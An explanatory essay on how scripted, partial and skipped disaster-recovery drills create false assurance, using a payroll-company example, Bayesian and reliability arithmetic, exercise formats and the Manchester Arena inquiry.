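# Scripted, partial and skipped recovery drills as sources of false assurance

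## What a recovery drill is and what it is meant to show

A recovery drill is a rehearsal of restoring a service, its data or a capability after an organization has lost it. The loss might come from a flood in a machine room, a bad software update, a deleted database or an intruder who encrypts the organization's files. Some drills are an hour's discussion around a table. In others, engineers switch a live service to another city and run it there. US federal agencies use a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. It includes a control for testing recovery plans, and each organization decides how often to test and by what method. The tests are meant to show whether the plan works and whether the organization is ready to carry it out.

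A drill gives only indirect evidence on either point. Staff rehearse one loss, usually a mild one, to learn about another that has not happened yet, and they learn more when the two are more alike. Organizations have good reasons to make drills less realistic, since realistic drills cost money and can cause outages. The danger is false assurance, which is more confidence in recovery than the evidence from drills supports.

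### One recovery, from the flood to the return

Suppose a company runs payroll for 400 employers from two data centres. The eastern one runs the daily operations. The western one, 300 kilometres away, holds the same software and receives a copy of every data change within minutes. Each night the company also sends a backup to a storage firm's vault.

Before anything goes wrong, the managers set two numbers. The recovery time objective is the longest outage they say they will accept for the service, and they choose four hours. The recovery point objective is the longest stretch of recent work, counted back from the moment of failure, that they will accept losing, and they choose fifteen minutes. In its *Disaster recovery planning guide*, Google Cloud warns that a service typically costs more to run as either number shrinks. It suggests tolerating a few minutes of data loss for records that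 users change often and several hours for records that rarely change.

The four-hour objective should follow from how long the whole business process can be down. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) calls this limit the maximum tolerable downtime and sets the recovery time objective below it, because the limit must also cover the work that people redo once the computers are back. If employers can go six hours without payroll and clerks need two hours to re-enter lost work, the computers must be restored within four. Both objectives are targets, and nobody at the company has yet measured how long a recovery takes or how much data it loses.

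The company also uses these numbers to choose what kind of standby site to buy. A cold site has space, power and network connections but no machines, a warm site has some of the equipment, and a hot site has all of it, configured and ready. Google Cloud compares them to ways of coping with a flat tyre. A cold site is like having no spare and waiting for help, a warm site is like stopping to fit a spare, and a hot site is like driving on a little slower with run-flat tyres. The payroll company's western site is close to hot, though engineers must still start some programs by hand.

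At 02:10 on the last Thursday of the month, a cooling pipe bursts above the eastern machines. Somebody has to notice, which can be hard because the monitoring software may be in the same wet room. If it fails, it sends no alerts, just as on a quiet night. In this case an alarm reaches the engineer on call at 02:25, and she has to work out whether the whole site has failed or only a cable. Swanson and colleagues list what such an assessment should establish, including the cause, the chance of further damage, the state of power and cooling, which equipment still works and how long normal service will take to return. She estimates that normal service will return in two days.

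Next, someone must decide whether to declare a disaster. The decision can be awkward, since moving the service will probably lose a few minutes of data and waiting uses up the four hours. Swanson and colleagues advise giving one named person the authority to activate the plan, with a named successor, and suggest activating it if the outage is likely to outlast the recovery time objective. Here the outage is expected to last two days and the objective is four hours, so the director declares a disaster at 03:00 and the staff start telephoning each other down a list. Email would be a poor choice at that hour, because the sender cannot know that anyone has read it. The plan may be out of reach for the first few hours, so Swanson and colleagues want recovery staff to know their parts without it.

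The next step is failover, in which the engineers move the service from its failed primary system to the standby. They make the western copy of the database the master copy, start the payroll programs and direct customers' traffic west. If the cause had been an intruder encrypting the data rather than a pipe soaking the machines, the automatic copying would have carried the damage west within minutes, and failover would have achieved nothing. The company would then need a full restoration, which means rebuilding the whole service from backups until it can do its normal work under normal load. This takes longer and is less familiar, because engineers have to prepare clean machines, install the software, fetch the backup from the vault, load it and start everything in an order that works. They also need precise instructions. Google Cloud considers "Run the restore script" too vague for a recovery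 plan and wants the exact command, with the location of the file.

Payroll needs more than a running program. It also has dependencies, which are the things a recovery needs to succeed, such as a login system, a network, a supplier or a person. The server that checks staff passwords may have been in the eastern building. The bank may accept payment files only from the eastern site's network addresses, and the one employee who knows who to call at the bank may be on holiday. Google Cloud advises organizations to have users sign in to the recovery environment before any disaster, and to check that the software they will install there has the right licences.

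Then someone has to check the data. The last change to reach the western site dates from 02:04, so the company has lost six minutes of work, well within its limit of fifteen. But if the eastern site sent a batch of salaries to the bank at 02:07, the western records show those salaries as unpaid, and a careless restart pays several thousand people twice. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from failures* suggests comparing copies of the database from before and after the failure. The payroll company would also have to compare its records with the bank's.

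At 05:30, three hours and twenty minutes after the flood, a test payslip comes out correctly. At 09:00 all 400 employers log in for the month-end run, and the western machines, which have never carried that many users, become very slow. Engineers add capacity, and the service carries its normal load by 10:00. Whether the company met its four-hour objective depends on whether the correct payslip or the return to normal load counts as recovery. Google Cloud recommends timing a test until the system resumes normal operations, and by that measure the company would have missed its objective by nearly four hours. A company may reasonably plan for reduced service during an emergency, as NIST allows, but it should set the acceptable reduction in advance.

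The last step is failback, the return of the service from the standby to the primary. It may come weeks later, and until then the company has no backup site. Engineers must copy the newer western data east, the reverse of the usual direction, then test the repaired site and switch customers back. Swanson and colleagues divide the process into three phases: activation and notification, recovery, and reconstitution. Failback is part of reconstitution, along with running old and new systems side by side, cleaning up and taking a fresh backup.

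### Scripted, partial and skipped drills

A drill that reproduced all of this would be expensive and somewhat dangerous, so organizations take shortcuts.

In a scripted drill, the participants know the time, scenario and steps in advance and prepare for them. The payroll company might hold one on a Saturday morning in May and tell everyone six weeks ahead. During the week before, engineers check that their passwords work at the western site. On the day, they shut the eastern systems down in order, wait for the last data to arrive in the west, and follow a printed list. The service is up in two hours and fifty minutes. The company now knows that the list works when everything else is in good order, but not whether anyone would notice the loss of the eastern site at two in the morning, whether the director's deputy would dare to declare a disaster, or whether the western database would start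 cleanly after a transaction was cut off midway.

This preparation is reasonable. Google Cloud recommends announcing the schedule and the expected behaviour of the systems, setting permissions beforehand, and preferring a replica to the live environment. These steps protect customers and keep a minor fault from disrupting the drill. They also remove several of the faults that a real emergency would expose, so a sensible drill can become a scripted one without anyone intending it.

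A partial drill leaves out some of the systems, people or steps that a real recovery needs. For example, the payroll company could move its database and programs west but leave the password server running in the east. To avoid paying someone by accident, it could send nothing to the bank and stop once the test payslip appears. The company would learn that the database can move, but not whether staff can log in when the eastern site is down, whether the bank will accept a file from the west, how the machines behave at month end or whether failback works. Running the same drill without warning would not fill these gaps, because the bank, for example, would still be left out.

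A drill's plan lists the deliberate omissions, but it cannot list dependencies that were left out because nobody knew they existed. NIST suggests that disrupting a system on purpose is often the best way to assess its resilience, partly because the disruption can reveal unexpected dependencies.

A skipped drill is a rehearsal that the organization's plan relies on but nobody has held. The payroll company has taken a backup every night for four years, and every morning the backup software has reported success. But no one has ever rebuilt the service from one of those backups, so the company doesn't know whether they contain everything the service needs, whether a decryption key is stored only on the machines that an intruder would encrypt, or whether loading the data takes five hours or five days. Swanson and colleagues advise testing regularly that staff can retrieve files from the backup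 tapes without errors or lost data. These tests cover only some files, and a full restoration requires much more.

A skipped drill is easy to overlook when another drill did take place. The company may have held a tabletop exercise about ransomware, in which participants talk through a scenario and operate nothing, and then considered the subject done. It could have chosen a functional exercise, in which staff perform their real tasks in a simulated setting, or a full-scale exercise, in which the real people, systems and sites carry out the recovery. All three are recovery drills, but they differ widely in coverage, which is the share of possible hidden recovery faults that a given drill could reveal. For example, a drill that sends a bank nothing cannot reveal that the bank refuses western payment files, however many times the drill is repeated.

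### Unprepared, or falsely assured

False assurance differs from lack of preparation. A second payroll company might have the same equipment and untried backups, but its managers have told the board in writing that they have never restored the service and don't know how long it would take. The board therefore keeps cash in reserve and has agreed with employers to repeat last month's pay in an emergency. This company is badly prepared but has no false assurance, because it claims nothing that it hasn't tested.

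The first company reports "recovery tested, 2 h 50 min" and on that basis signs contracts promising service within four hours. It may well be the better prepared of the two, since its engineers have carried out at least one failover, but it has not shown that it can keep that promise. The gap between what people believe and what the drills support matters most, and a company can close it by testing more or claiming less.

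Limiting a drill does not in itself create false assurance. If the company records that it moved the database in daylight, with the password server running and without involving the bank, readers can judge what the drill left untested. False assurance tends to arise when the board or a customer sees only the word "passed".

### A drill as a test and a drill as training

Some of the confusion comes from using one event both to test systems and to validate a plan. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) reserves the word "test" for systems and their components, which engineers judge by quantifiable measures in conditions as close to real operation as possible. It defines an exercise as a simulated emergency used to validate a plan, and training as teaching people their roles and the skills they need for them. The guide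 acknowledges that many people use "test" and "exercise" interchangeably. The term "recovery drill" covers both. Training overlaps with them too, because NIST lets an organization count participation in a test or exercise towards its training requirements.

The two purposes, training and testing, conflict for the organizer. Suppose a new engineer gets stuck during the Saturday drill because the printed list omits a password, and an older colleague supplies it from memory. This is what should happen in training, because the newcomer learns the procedure and the drill continues. But it undermines the test, because the drill will be recorded as a success even though the list is incomplete and the recovery depended on a colleague who might be unavailable in a real emergency.

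A poor test may therefore still be useful practice. People who have walked through a failover several times, even from a script, will probably take up their roles faster in a real outage. Such practice is also one way to reach the goal Swanson and colleagues set, that staff can work without the written plan. An organization can reasonably call such a drill training, but it runs into difficulty when it later cites the drill as proof that it can recover.

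### The reconstitution test

Another kind of drill, the reconstitution test, requires people to rebuild a capability without the tools or experts they normally rely on. At an AI developer, that means without its AI systems. (This has little to do with the reconstitution phase in Swanson and colleagues, which is the return to normal operation.) The payroll company could run such a test by sending the older colleague home and seeing whether the others could still restore the service.

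AI developers face this question because their AI systems now write much of their code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports that by the company's own count Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. An employee quoted there describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". One person's remark does not show what the staff as a whole could do unaided. But if Claude stays switched on during a drill, a successful repair shows that the engineer and Claude can fix the system together, but it does not show how much the engineer contributed.

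## How much a passed drill should raise confidence

The repair is weak evidence of skill because a much less able engineer might have done the same with Claude's help. Similarly, passing a recovery drill is good evidence that recovery works only if a company with broken recovery would probably have failed the drill.

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, turns this into arithmetic. Take the confidence, before the drill, that recovery works, and multiply it by the chance that a working recovery passes. Then divide by the total chance of a pass, counting working and broken recoveries alike. In symbols, W means that recovery works, B means that it is broken, and the upright bar means "given":

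P(W | pass) = P(pass | W) × P(W) / [P(pass | W) × P(W) + P(pass | B) × P(B)]

Statisticians call P(W), the confidence before the drill, the prior. Suppose the payroll company's managers start at 60%, and a working recovery passes 95% of the time. (In the other 5%, something incidental goes wrong, such as a mistyped command.) Among 1,000 companies in this position, recovery works at 600, and 570 of those pass. Recovery is broken at the other 400. If the drill is so demanding that a broken recovery passes only 5% of the time, 20 of those 400 also pass. So 570 of the 590 companies that pass can recover, and a pass raises confidence from 60% to about 97%.

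If the drill is so easy that a broken recovery passes 80% of the time, 320 of the companies that can't recover will pass. Only 570 of the 890 companies that pass can recover, or about 64%, so a pass raises the managers' confidence by four percentage points. The payroll company's partial drill, which left out the password server and the bank, may well have been this easy.

The difference comes from coverage. If a broken recovery has one serious fault, and the drill catches every fault it is able to catch, the broken recovery passes with probability one minus the coverage. The gentle drill has 20% coverage, so a broken recovery passes it 80% of the time. The demanding drill has 95% coverage, so a broken recovery passes it 5% of the time.

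A failure in the gentle drill is more informative than a pass, and that alone can make an easy drill worth holding. Of the 110 companies that fail it, only 30 have a working recovery, so a failure lowers confidence from 60% to 27%.

Repeating a gentle drill adds almost nothing to the confidence gained from the first pass, because the repeat leaves out the same things. Even if each gentle drill had an independent 20% chance of exposing the fault, it would take about seventeen passes in a row to raise confidence as much as one pass in the demanding drill.

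### Grounds for the prior

The 60% starting figure was an assumption. Two studies of real failures, both at least a decade old, give reasons to hesitate before starting much higher, even for a company with a hot site and competent engineers.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used programs for storing and processing data across many machines. Developers had built these programs to survive the loss of a machine, but 48 of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access. In 92% of those 48, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal, but the code for handling it was faulty. The same was true of 25% of the milder failures.

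Some of the faults were crude. In one program, the developers had left a "TODO" note in place of the code for handling a rare restart, and the omission took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures, including 23% in which the faulty code would have failed the first time any test ran it. The developers had tested these programs intensively, in some cases by injecting errors, but had never properly run some of the code that mattered most in an emergency.

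In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) used 1,247 news stories and public post-mortems to study 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. They asked why services with so much spare equipment still went down, and concluded that spare equipment helps only if the service detects the failure, switches over correctly and finds the backup in working order. Each of these steps failed in some outages. Monitoring missed memory leaks and a surge in login requests, failover code failed to start backup generators, and a primary network device and its backup had the same memory fault. In one case the service did switch to another data centre, but the caches there, which normally spare the database from repeated requests, were empty, so the database received a sudden spike in load.

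These findings make it hard to defend a prior of 95% for a recovery that has never run in a real failure. They do not provide a replacement prior, because both studies started from failures. Bad error handling was involved in 92% of the catastrophes, but the share of all error handling that is bad could be far smaller. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show the many errors that software catches and handles correctly. Gunawi and colleagues likewise do not count successful failovers, which rarely make the news, and they found no stated cause for 355 of the 597 outages. Customers cannot easily look up a better figure either. According to *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation like the one for cars.

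Since the prior is so uncertain, it is worth checking how much the answer depends on it. The same two drills give these results:

| Confidence before the drill | After passing the demanding drill | After passing the gentle drill |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 34% |
| 60% | 97% | 64% |
| 90% | 99% | 91% |

After a pass in the demanding drill, a pessimist and an optimist differ in their confidence by about ten points. They still differ by 57 points after a pass in the gentle drill, because it barely changes what either of them believed.

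### Five passes and no failures

Suppose the company has held the same drill every year for five years and never failed. It is possible to ask how unreliable recovery could still be, given that record, without choosing a prior at all. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the answer for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. If each drill fails with probability p, then n drills in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

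(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one pass the bound is 95%, which rules out very little. It falls to 45% after five passes and 14% after twenty. To bring it below 5%, the company would need 59 passes, or 59 years of annual drills.

A recovery process that failed 45% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing five drills in a row. The 45% figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate of the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower.

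Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless because a few patients came through unhurt, and they cite an earlier caution that zero bad results in a small sample can produce unreasonable optimism. A small sample can still rule out a very high rate of harm. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with that treatment is below 31%. Seven passed drills would likewise be enough to rule out a recovery process that fails one time in three, but far too few to support a promise of 99% reliability.

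*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* approximates the 95% bound as three divided by n for samples above about thirty. It also advises reviewers who meet a claim of "no adverse events" to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for adverse events. A report of "twenty drills, no failures" usually gives only the number of drills.

The formula assumes that the drills are independent, that the chance of failure stays the same from one to the next and, above all, that the drills resemble the real event. Twenty passes on quiet Saturday mornings put an upper limit of 14% on the chance of failing a twenty-first drill under the same conditions. That limit applies to a flood at month end only if the drills were like the flood in every respect that matters. The company has never held a drill that tested whether the bank will accept a western file,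 so n is zero and the record sets no upper limit on the chance that the bank will reject one.

### Testing part of a valve

Engineers who maintain emergency equipment have worked on this problem for decades. A shutdown valve on a pipeline may stand open for years before it has to close in an emergency. If it seizes in the meantime, nobody will know until somebody tests it or the emergency comes. Closing it fully often means stopping the plant, which is expensive and carries some risk. Operators therefore often use a partial-stroke test, moving the valve perhaps 15% of the way. This shows whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it will shut tightly.

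International standards for such equipment, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, use a measure called the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the equipment will not work at a random moment when someone needs it. For a single device with both partial and full tests, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give this approximation:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ cλT₁/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2

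λ (lambda) is the rate at which dangerous hidden faults arise, in faults per year, and c is the coverage of the partial test. T₁ is the time between partial tests and T₂ the time between full tests, both in years. The formula divides by two because a fault arises, on average, midway between two tests and so stays hidden for half the interval. The first term covers faults that the partial test can find, and the second covers the rest, which stay hidden until the full test.

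For the payroll company, a full test would be a failover or full restoration with every dependency included and a normal load. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of 0.1 a year, the partial drill has a coverage of 0.6, and the company runs the partial drill yearly and a full test every ten years. Faults the partial drill can detect contribute 0.6 × 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.03, and those only the full test can detect contribute 0.4 × 0.1 × 10/2 = 0.20, for a total of 0.23. Running the partial drill every quarter would reduce the total only to about 0.21. A full test every year, with no partial drills, would reduce it to 0.05.

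The approximation works well for small probabilities but is rough at these values. If faults arise at random at a constant rate, the exact averages are about 0.20, 0.18 and 0.048. The order is the same, and extra partial drills still achieve very little here.

*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, shows the limit of partial tests with made-up figures for a valve. With a full test every four years, the valve's average probability of failure is 0.032. Adding quarterly partial tests cuts this to 0.015, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because that much comes from faults the partial test cannot find. According to Control Global's *SIS*, those faults account for most of the probability of failure when (1 − c)T₂ is larger than cT₁, where c is the partial test's coverage (the share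 of faults it can find), T₁ is the time between partial tests and T₂ is the time between full tests. With yearly partial drills and a full test every ten years, this is the case unless coverage exceeds 91%.

According to Rausand and Lundteigen, some operators add partial tests to improve safety, keeping full tests as frequent as before. Others add them to save money by justifying longer gaps between full tests, which is reasonable if they calculate the effect on risk. In the payroll example, quarterly partial drills would allow the company to extend the gap between full tests from one year to about two at the same level of risk, but not to ten.

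All of this depends on the coverage figure, and Rausand and Lundteigen warn that a perfect formula cannot make up for an unrealistic figure. They suggest listing the kinds of fault and weighting each by how common it is. The engineer then judges whether the test could reveal each kind and whether the reported result would be reliable. Suppose half of the payroll company's likely faults lie in the database and programs, and its partial drill would reveal nine in ten of those. The other half concern logins, the bank, month-end load and failback, and the drill would reveal none of them, so coverage is 0.45. If colleagues quietly fix a third of the faults that appear, as the older engineer did by supplying a missing password from memory, coverage falls to 0.30.

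Those weights are guesses, because a payroll company has at best its own incident log to base them on, whereas valve engineers can use handbooks of past failures. The engineers' simplest calculations can also overrate full tests by treating them as perfect, which would require test conditions identical to those of a real emergency. Valve Magazine (2017) puts the typical effectiveness of a test that only confirms a valve can close all the way at about 70%. The formula is therefore more useful to a company for comparing drill programmes than for predicting how often recovery will fail.

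### How the evidence ages

Even a demanding drill shows only that recovery worked on the day. If new hidden faults arise at a rate of 0.1 a year and nobody notices them, the 97% confidence after a pass falls to about 87% a year later. At 0.5 a year, it falls to about 59%, slightly below the 60% the managers started with. The higher rate may be realistic for a service whose engineers change its software every week, although hardly any organization will have measured it.

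A valve mostly ages through wear, but a recovery procedure can also stop working because people change what it depends on. An engineer moves a key to a new server, the bank replaces its file format, or the person who knew the procedure leaves. Upgrades were the most common known cause of the outages that Gunawi and colleagues studied, with 54 cases, or 16% of the causes they could identify. In many of those cases, developers had tested the upgrade separately, and it failed only in the full live service. An upgrade to the main site can likewise break a recovery procedure if engineers test the upgrade only at that site.

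Changes to the test can matter too. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a white paper from a maker of industrial control systems, lists missed tests, longer test intervals, altered test procedures and replaced components among the changes that can make an old reliability figure wrong. The company's documents may still show the old figure after any of these changes, so a list of what has changed since the last pass is more informative than the date of that pass.

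HSE's rule of thumb is that the rate of real emergencies multiplied by the interval between tests should be much less than one, so that a test reveals a fault before an emergency does. For faults that a partial test cannot find, the relevant interval is the one between full tests. If the payroll company expects to lose a site once in twenty years and holds a full test every ten, the product is 0.5, which is too high. There is a fair chance that a flood will come before a full test has checked the bank connection.

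### Lucky escapes

The calculations so far assume that people consider how a result came about when they judge it. Experiments on near-misses, in which chance helped avert a failure, suggest that they often don't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people tend to judge near-misses as successes, feel less at risk after them and then make riskier choices.

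In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, students ran a simulated operation day by day for payoffs and could consult estimates of damage to their vehicle's wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on past failures, but gave only one of them an additional paragraph about near-misses. A difference between the groups therefore could not come from one having better statistics about the danger.

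*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) links the effect to base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to how often something happens in general (the prior, in Bayes' rule) and too much to one vivid result. Training may not correct this. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports research in which pilots also appeared to judge close calls partly by their outcomes.

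A near-miss can make people either more or less likely to prepare, depending on its nature, Dillon writes in an article about hurricanes on PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin that links underestimating danger to near-misses that people interpret as disasters that did not occur.

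The students were running a simulated vehicle, not restoring a database, so applying the result to recovery drills is an inference. It seems a fair one, because drills produce many such escapes. In one, the older engineer happened to remember the password, and a manager who sees only the recorded time will probably feel safer because of it.

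## What tabletop, functional and full-scale exercises can establish

A manager who sees only a recorded time and the word "passed" can't tell whether people talked for two hours, worked through a simulated emergency or moved a live service to another city. Each format leaves a different record and so supports different claims about recovery.

Most of the vocabulary comes from two American guides. Grance and colleagues wrote theirs for IT plans within a single organization. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020) for emergency planners across the country. FEMA divides exercises into discussion-based ones, such as the tabletop, and operations-based ones, such as the functional and full-scale exercise.

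The guides define a full-scale exercise differently. Grance and colleagues treat it as the widest kind of functional exercise, covering every element of the plan but with staff still acting in a simulated setting. FEMA treats it as a separate format in which real people and equipment move. FEMA's stricter definition is more useful for weighing evidence, because under the broader one the payroll company could claim a full-scale exercise without ever starting its western database.

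Grance and colleagues keep exercises out of the live environment. Only tests involve real machines, and a test can cover one component, one system or everything that supports a plan. Cutting the power to a server is a test, and so is timing how long a chain of phone calls takes to reach everyone. The payroll company's Saturday failover would therefore count as a test, not an exercise. Grance and colleagues expect an organization to train people first, then hold exercises, then run tests.

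### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants sit in a classroom or small groups while a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions. At the payroll company, the facilitator might begin: "It is 02:25 and the eastern site has stopped responding. Who finds out, and who do they ring?" The on-call engineer answers, the director says what she would do next, and the facilitator adds a complication, perhaps that the director is on a flight.

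Observers can write down what people said, where they disagreed and which questions nobody could answer. After an exercise, participants usually hold a debrief, which Grance and colleagues also call a hotwash, and the organizers put the findings into an after action report. That report is evidence of what people believe. If the director and her deputy both say that the deputy can declare a disaster in the director's absence, the company has reasonable evidence that they agree.

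A tabletop exercise is weak evidence about anything outside the room. Participants report what they would do and what they expect to happen, so an assumption they all share goes unchallenged. Suppose everyone at the table believes that staff can log in at the western site. An engineer says "then we log in and start the database", and the facilitator moves on to the next question. In fact the login would fail because the password server is in the flooded building, but the discussion gives participants no way to find that out.

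The format is therefore good at finding conflicting beliefs, because two people give different answers and somebody notices, but it misses wrong beliefs that everyone shares. Organizers can reduce this problem by inviting someone who doesn't share the assumption. A person from the bank, for example, might point out that it accepts files only from the eastern addresses. A facilitator can also ask for proof, such as having the engineer find the supplier's telephone number in the plan. Both methods still depend on somebody thinking to invite the bank or ask about the number.

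A tabletop exercise takes an afternoon, needs no spare equipment and can't cause an outage, so a company can hold one whenever its staff or plans change. It is also well suited to finding unclear authority, which engineers can't find by testing machines. If the operations manager and the head of security each think that the other decides when to disconnect the network, an hour's discussion will probably reveal the misunderstanding before an attack happens.

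A tabletop exercise can also explore events that would be too dangerous to stage. The payroll company can't flood both data centres or let a real intruder into its live systems, but it can ask its managers what they would do if an intruder had encrypted both sites and was reading their email, and whether they would pay a ransom. It can then change one fact and ask again, working through several versions of a disaster in one afternoon, which is impossible in any exercise that moves real equipment.

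### Functional exercises

The organizers of a functional exercise prepare a timed list of events and send them to participants as messages called injects. For example, at 09:10 an engineer receives a printed alarm. At 09:25 someone playing an angry employer rings the help desk, and at 09:40 someone playing the bank asks whether it should hold the day's payments. Participants have to respond without knowing what is coming next.

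Observers can record much more than in a tabletop, including when each message arrived, who dealt with it, what that person did and how long it took. Grance and colleagues provide a sample form for tracking injects. With such a record, the company can find that an alarm waited 25 minutes in the wrong inbox, or that one person received eleven requests in 15 minutes and answered four. Tabletop participants rarely notice this kind of overload, because they speak in turn and the scenario pauses while they talk.

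The simulated setting is also the main weakness. When an engineer "starts" the western database, a member of the exercise staff tells her whether it worked, based only on what the designers expected. If the designers didn't know that the bank refuses western payment files, the simulated bank will accept one. So a functional exercise exposes false beliefs about how people behave, but it can miss a false belief about a machine or a supplier if the designers share it.

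For the same reason, the times in a tabletop exercise's record need to be separated into measured and invented ones. If staff took 35 minutes to agree that the event was a disaster, that time was measured with people under some pressure, but a 20-minute database load time is made up because nobody actually loaded it.

### Full-scale exercises and tests of systems

A full-scale exercise shows how the real systems respond, so nobody has to make up their responses. Engineers start the real database at the standby site, staff try to log in, and observers can check their notes against the system logs. The exercise also reveals problems that arise when people and equipment are working at the same time. For example, the help desk, the director and the bank may all be trying to call the engineer who is loading the data.

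Many questions don't need a full-scale exercise. One engineer can check whether last night's backup is readable by loading it onto a spare machine. The company can repeat a system test like this every week, but the test leaves out the people who must notice the loss, decide what to do and tell customers.

The table shows how far each exercise format can support seven common claims. "Yes" means observers can see what is claimed happen if the organizers run the exercise properly. "In part" means the exercise shows only some of what is claimed, or shows it only if the organizers make a particular choice. "No" means a good result doesn't support the claim, although a bad result may still refute it.

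| Claim | Tabletop | Functional | Full-scale | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People know their roles | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contact lists work | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Authority to decide is clear | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Backups can be read | No | No | In part | Yes |
| The service restores within its objective | No | No | Yes | In part |
| The standby carries full load | No | No | In part | In part |
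| Staff can cope without key experts | No | In part | In part | No |

Participants in a tabletop exercise can describe their roles, which is some evidence that they know them, but in functional and full-scale exercises they have to perform them. A system test involves only the engineers who run it, so the company doesn't learn whether the director or the help desk can perform their roles.

In a tabletop exercise, participants may notice that a contact list names a colleague who has left, but they don't call the numbers. In a functional exercise, staff may call each other, but the exercise staff usually play outside parties such as the bank, so those numbers go untested. A full-scale exercise has to reach the real contacts. A test of the call chain does too, at a tiny fraction of the cost, although a daytime test doesn't show who would answer at night.

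A tabletop exercise is a good way to check who has the authority to declare a disaster, if the deputies attend. In a functional exercise, observers can see who makes the decision. A full-scale exercise may be less informative than either, because management usually approves the date weeks ahead and nobody then has to declare a disaster. A system test doesn't involve this decision.

Nobody loads a backup in a tabletop exercise, or in a functional exercise with simulated machines. A full-scale exercise uses one only if the organizers choose restoration over failover. A system test can show directly whether a backup works, but only for the files it restores.

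A tabletop exercise can only estimate whether recovery will meet the recovery time objective. In a functional exercise, staff time the human steps but use invented times for the technical ones. Engineers running a system test time the machines but leave out how long people take to notice the failure and decide what to do. Only a full-scale exercise can measure the full time from the failure to the return of normal service, and the result holds for conditions like those of that day.

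Discussing load or simulating it on paper doesn't show whether the standby can carry full load. A full-scale exercise shows this only if the standby takes the busiest normal traffic, which few organizers will choose for a first attempt. Engineers can also generate artificial traffic in a system test, which helps to the extent that it resembles the traffic 400 employers produce at month end.

Staff at a tabletop exercise may say they would manage without a key expert, but they may not know how often they rely on that person. Functional and full-scale exercises can test that claim only if the organizers keep the expert out of the building and off the telephone, and a functional exercise tests it only for the tasks it simulates realistically. Experts often run the system tests themselves, so those tests may not show whether other staff could manage without them.

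The best format therefore depends on the claim being tested. A company with little money might learn more from a tabletop with the deputies present, a call-chain test and a weekly trial restore than from one cautious full-scale exercise, but the company still wouldn't know how long a whole recovery takes.

### From a finding to a better response

None of this shows that exercises improve the next real response. The debrief after an exercise collects the participants' own views, and people who have spent a day on something tend to think they learned from it. They may be right, but they would also feel more confident if the exercise had given them false assurance. Better evidence would come from comparing the real emergency responses of organizations that held exercises with those of similar organizations that didn't. That comparison is difficult because emergencies are rare and differ from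 one another, and because organizations that hold more exercises are probably better run in other ways.

A single case can at least show what happened to an exercise's findings. In May 2016, police, fire and ambulance services in Manchester held Exercise Winchester Accord at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre. According to The Independent, it followed the attacks in Paris the previous November and included a staged assault by suicide bombers and gunmen. It was close to a full-scale exercise because it used real responders at a real site.

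The exercise went badly. ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021) reports evidence to the later public inquiry that a police inspector refused to let the fire and ambulance services in, which delayed them by 90 minutes. The force duty officer, the police inspector who directs the first stage of a response from the control room, also had more to do than one person could manage. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan for a similar attack.

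In July 2016 another exercise, Sherman, simulated an attack in the City Room, the area outside the main doors of Manchester Arena. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reports that the police inspectorate also warned the force, about six months before the real attack, that it relied too heavily on the force duty officer.

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room. Armed officers arrived quickly and established that no armed terrorist was there, but the rest of the response was much slower. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) found that the services' commanders did not gather in one place and had no effective communication. Only one paramedic was in the City Room during the first 44 minutes, and only three in total went in to assess and treat the injured. Police officers, Arena staff and members of the public carried people out on advertising hoardings, crowd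 barriers and tables. Fire crews, who had suitable stretchers, arrived about two hours after the explosion. The Inquiry concluded that one of those who died would probably have survived if the response had been better, and that there was a remote possibility of saving another.

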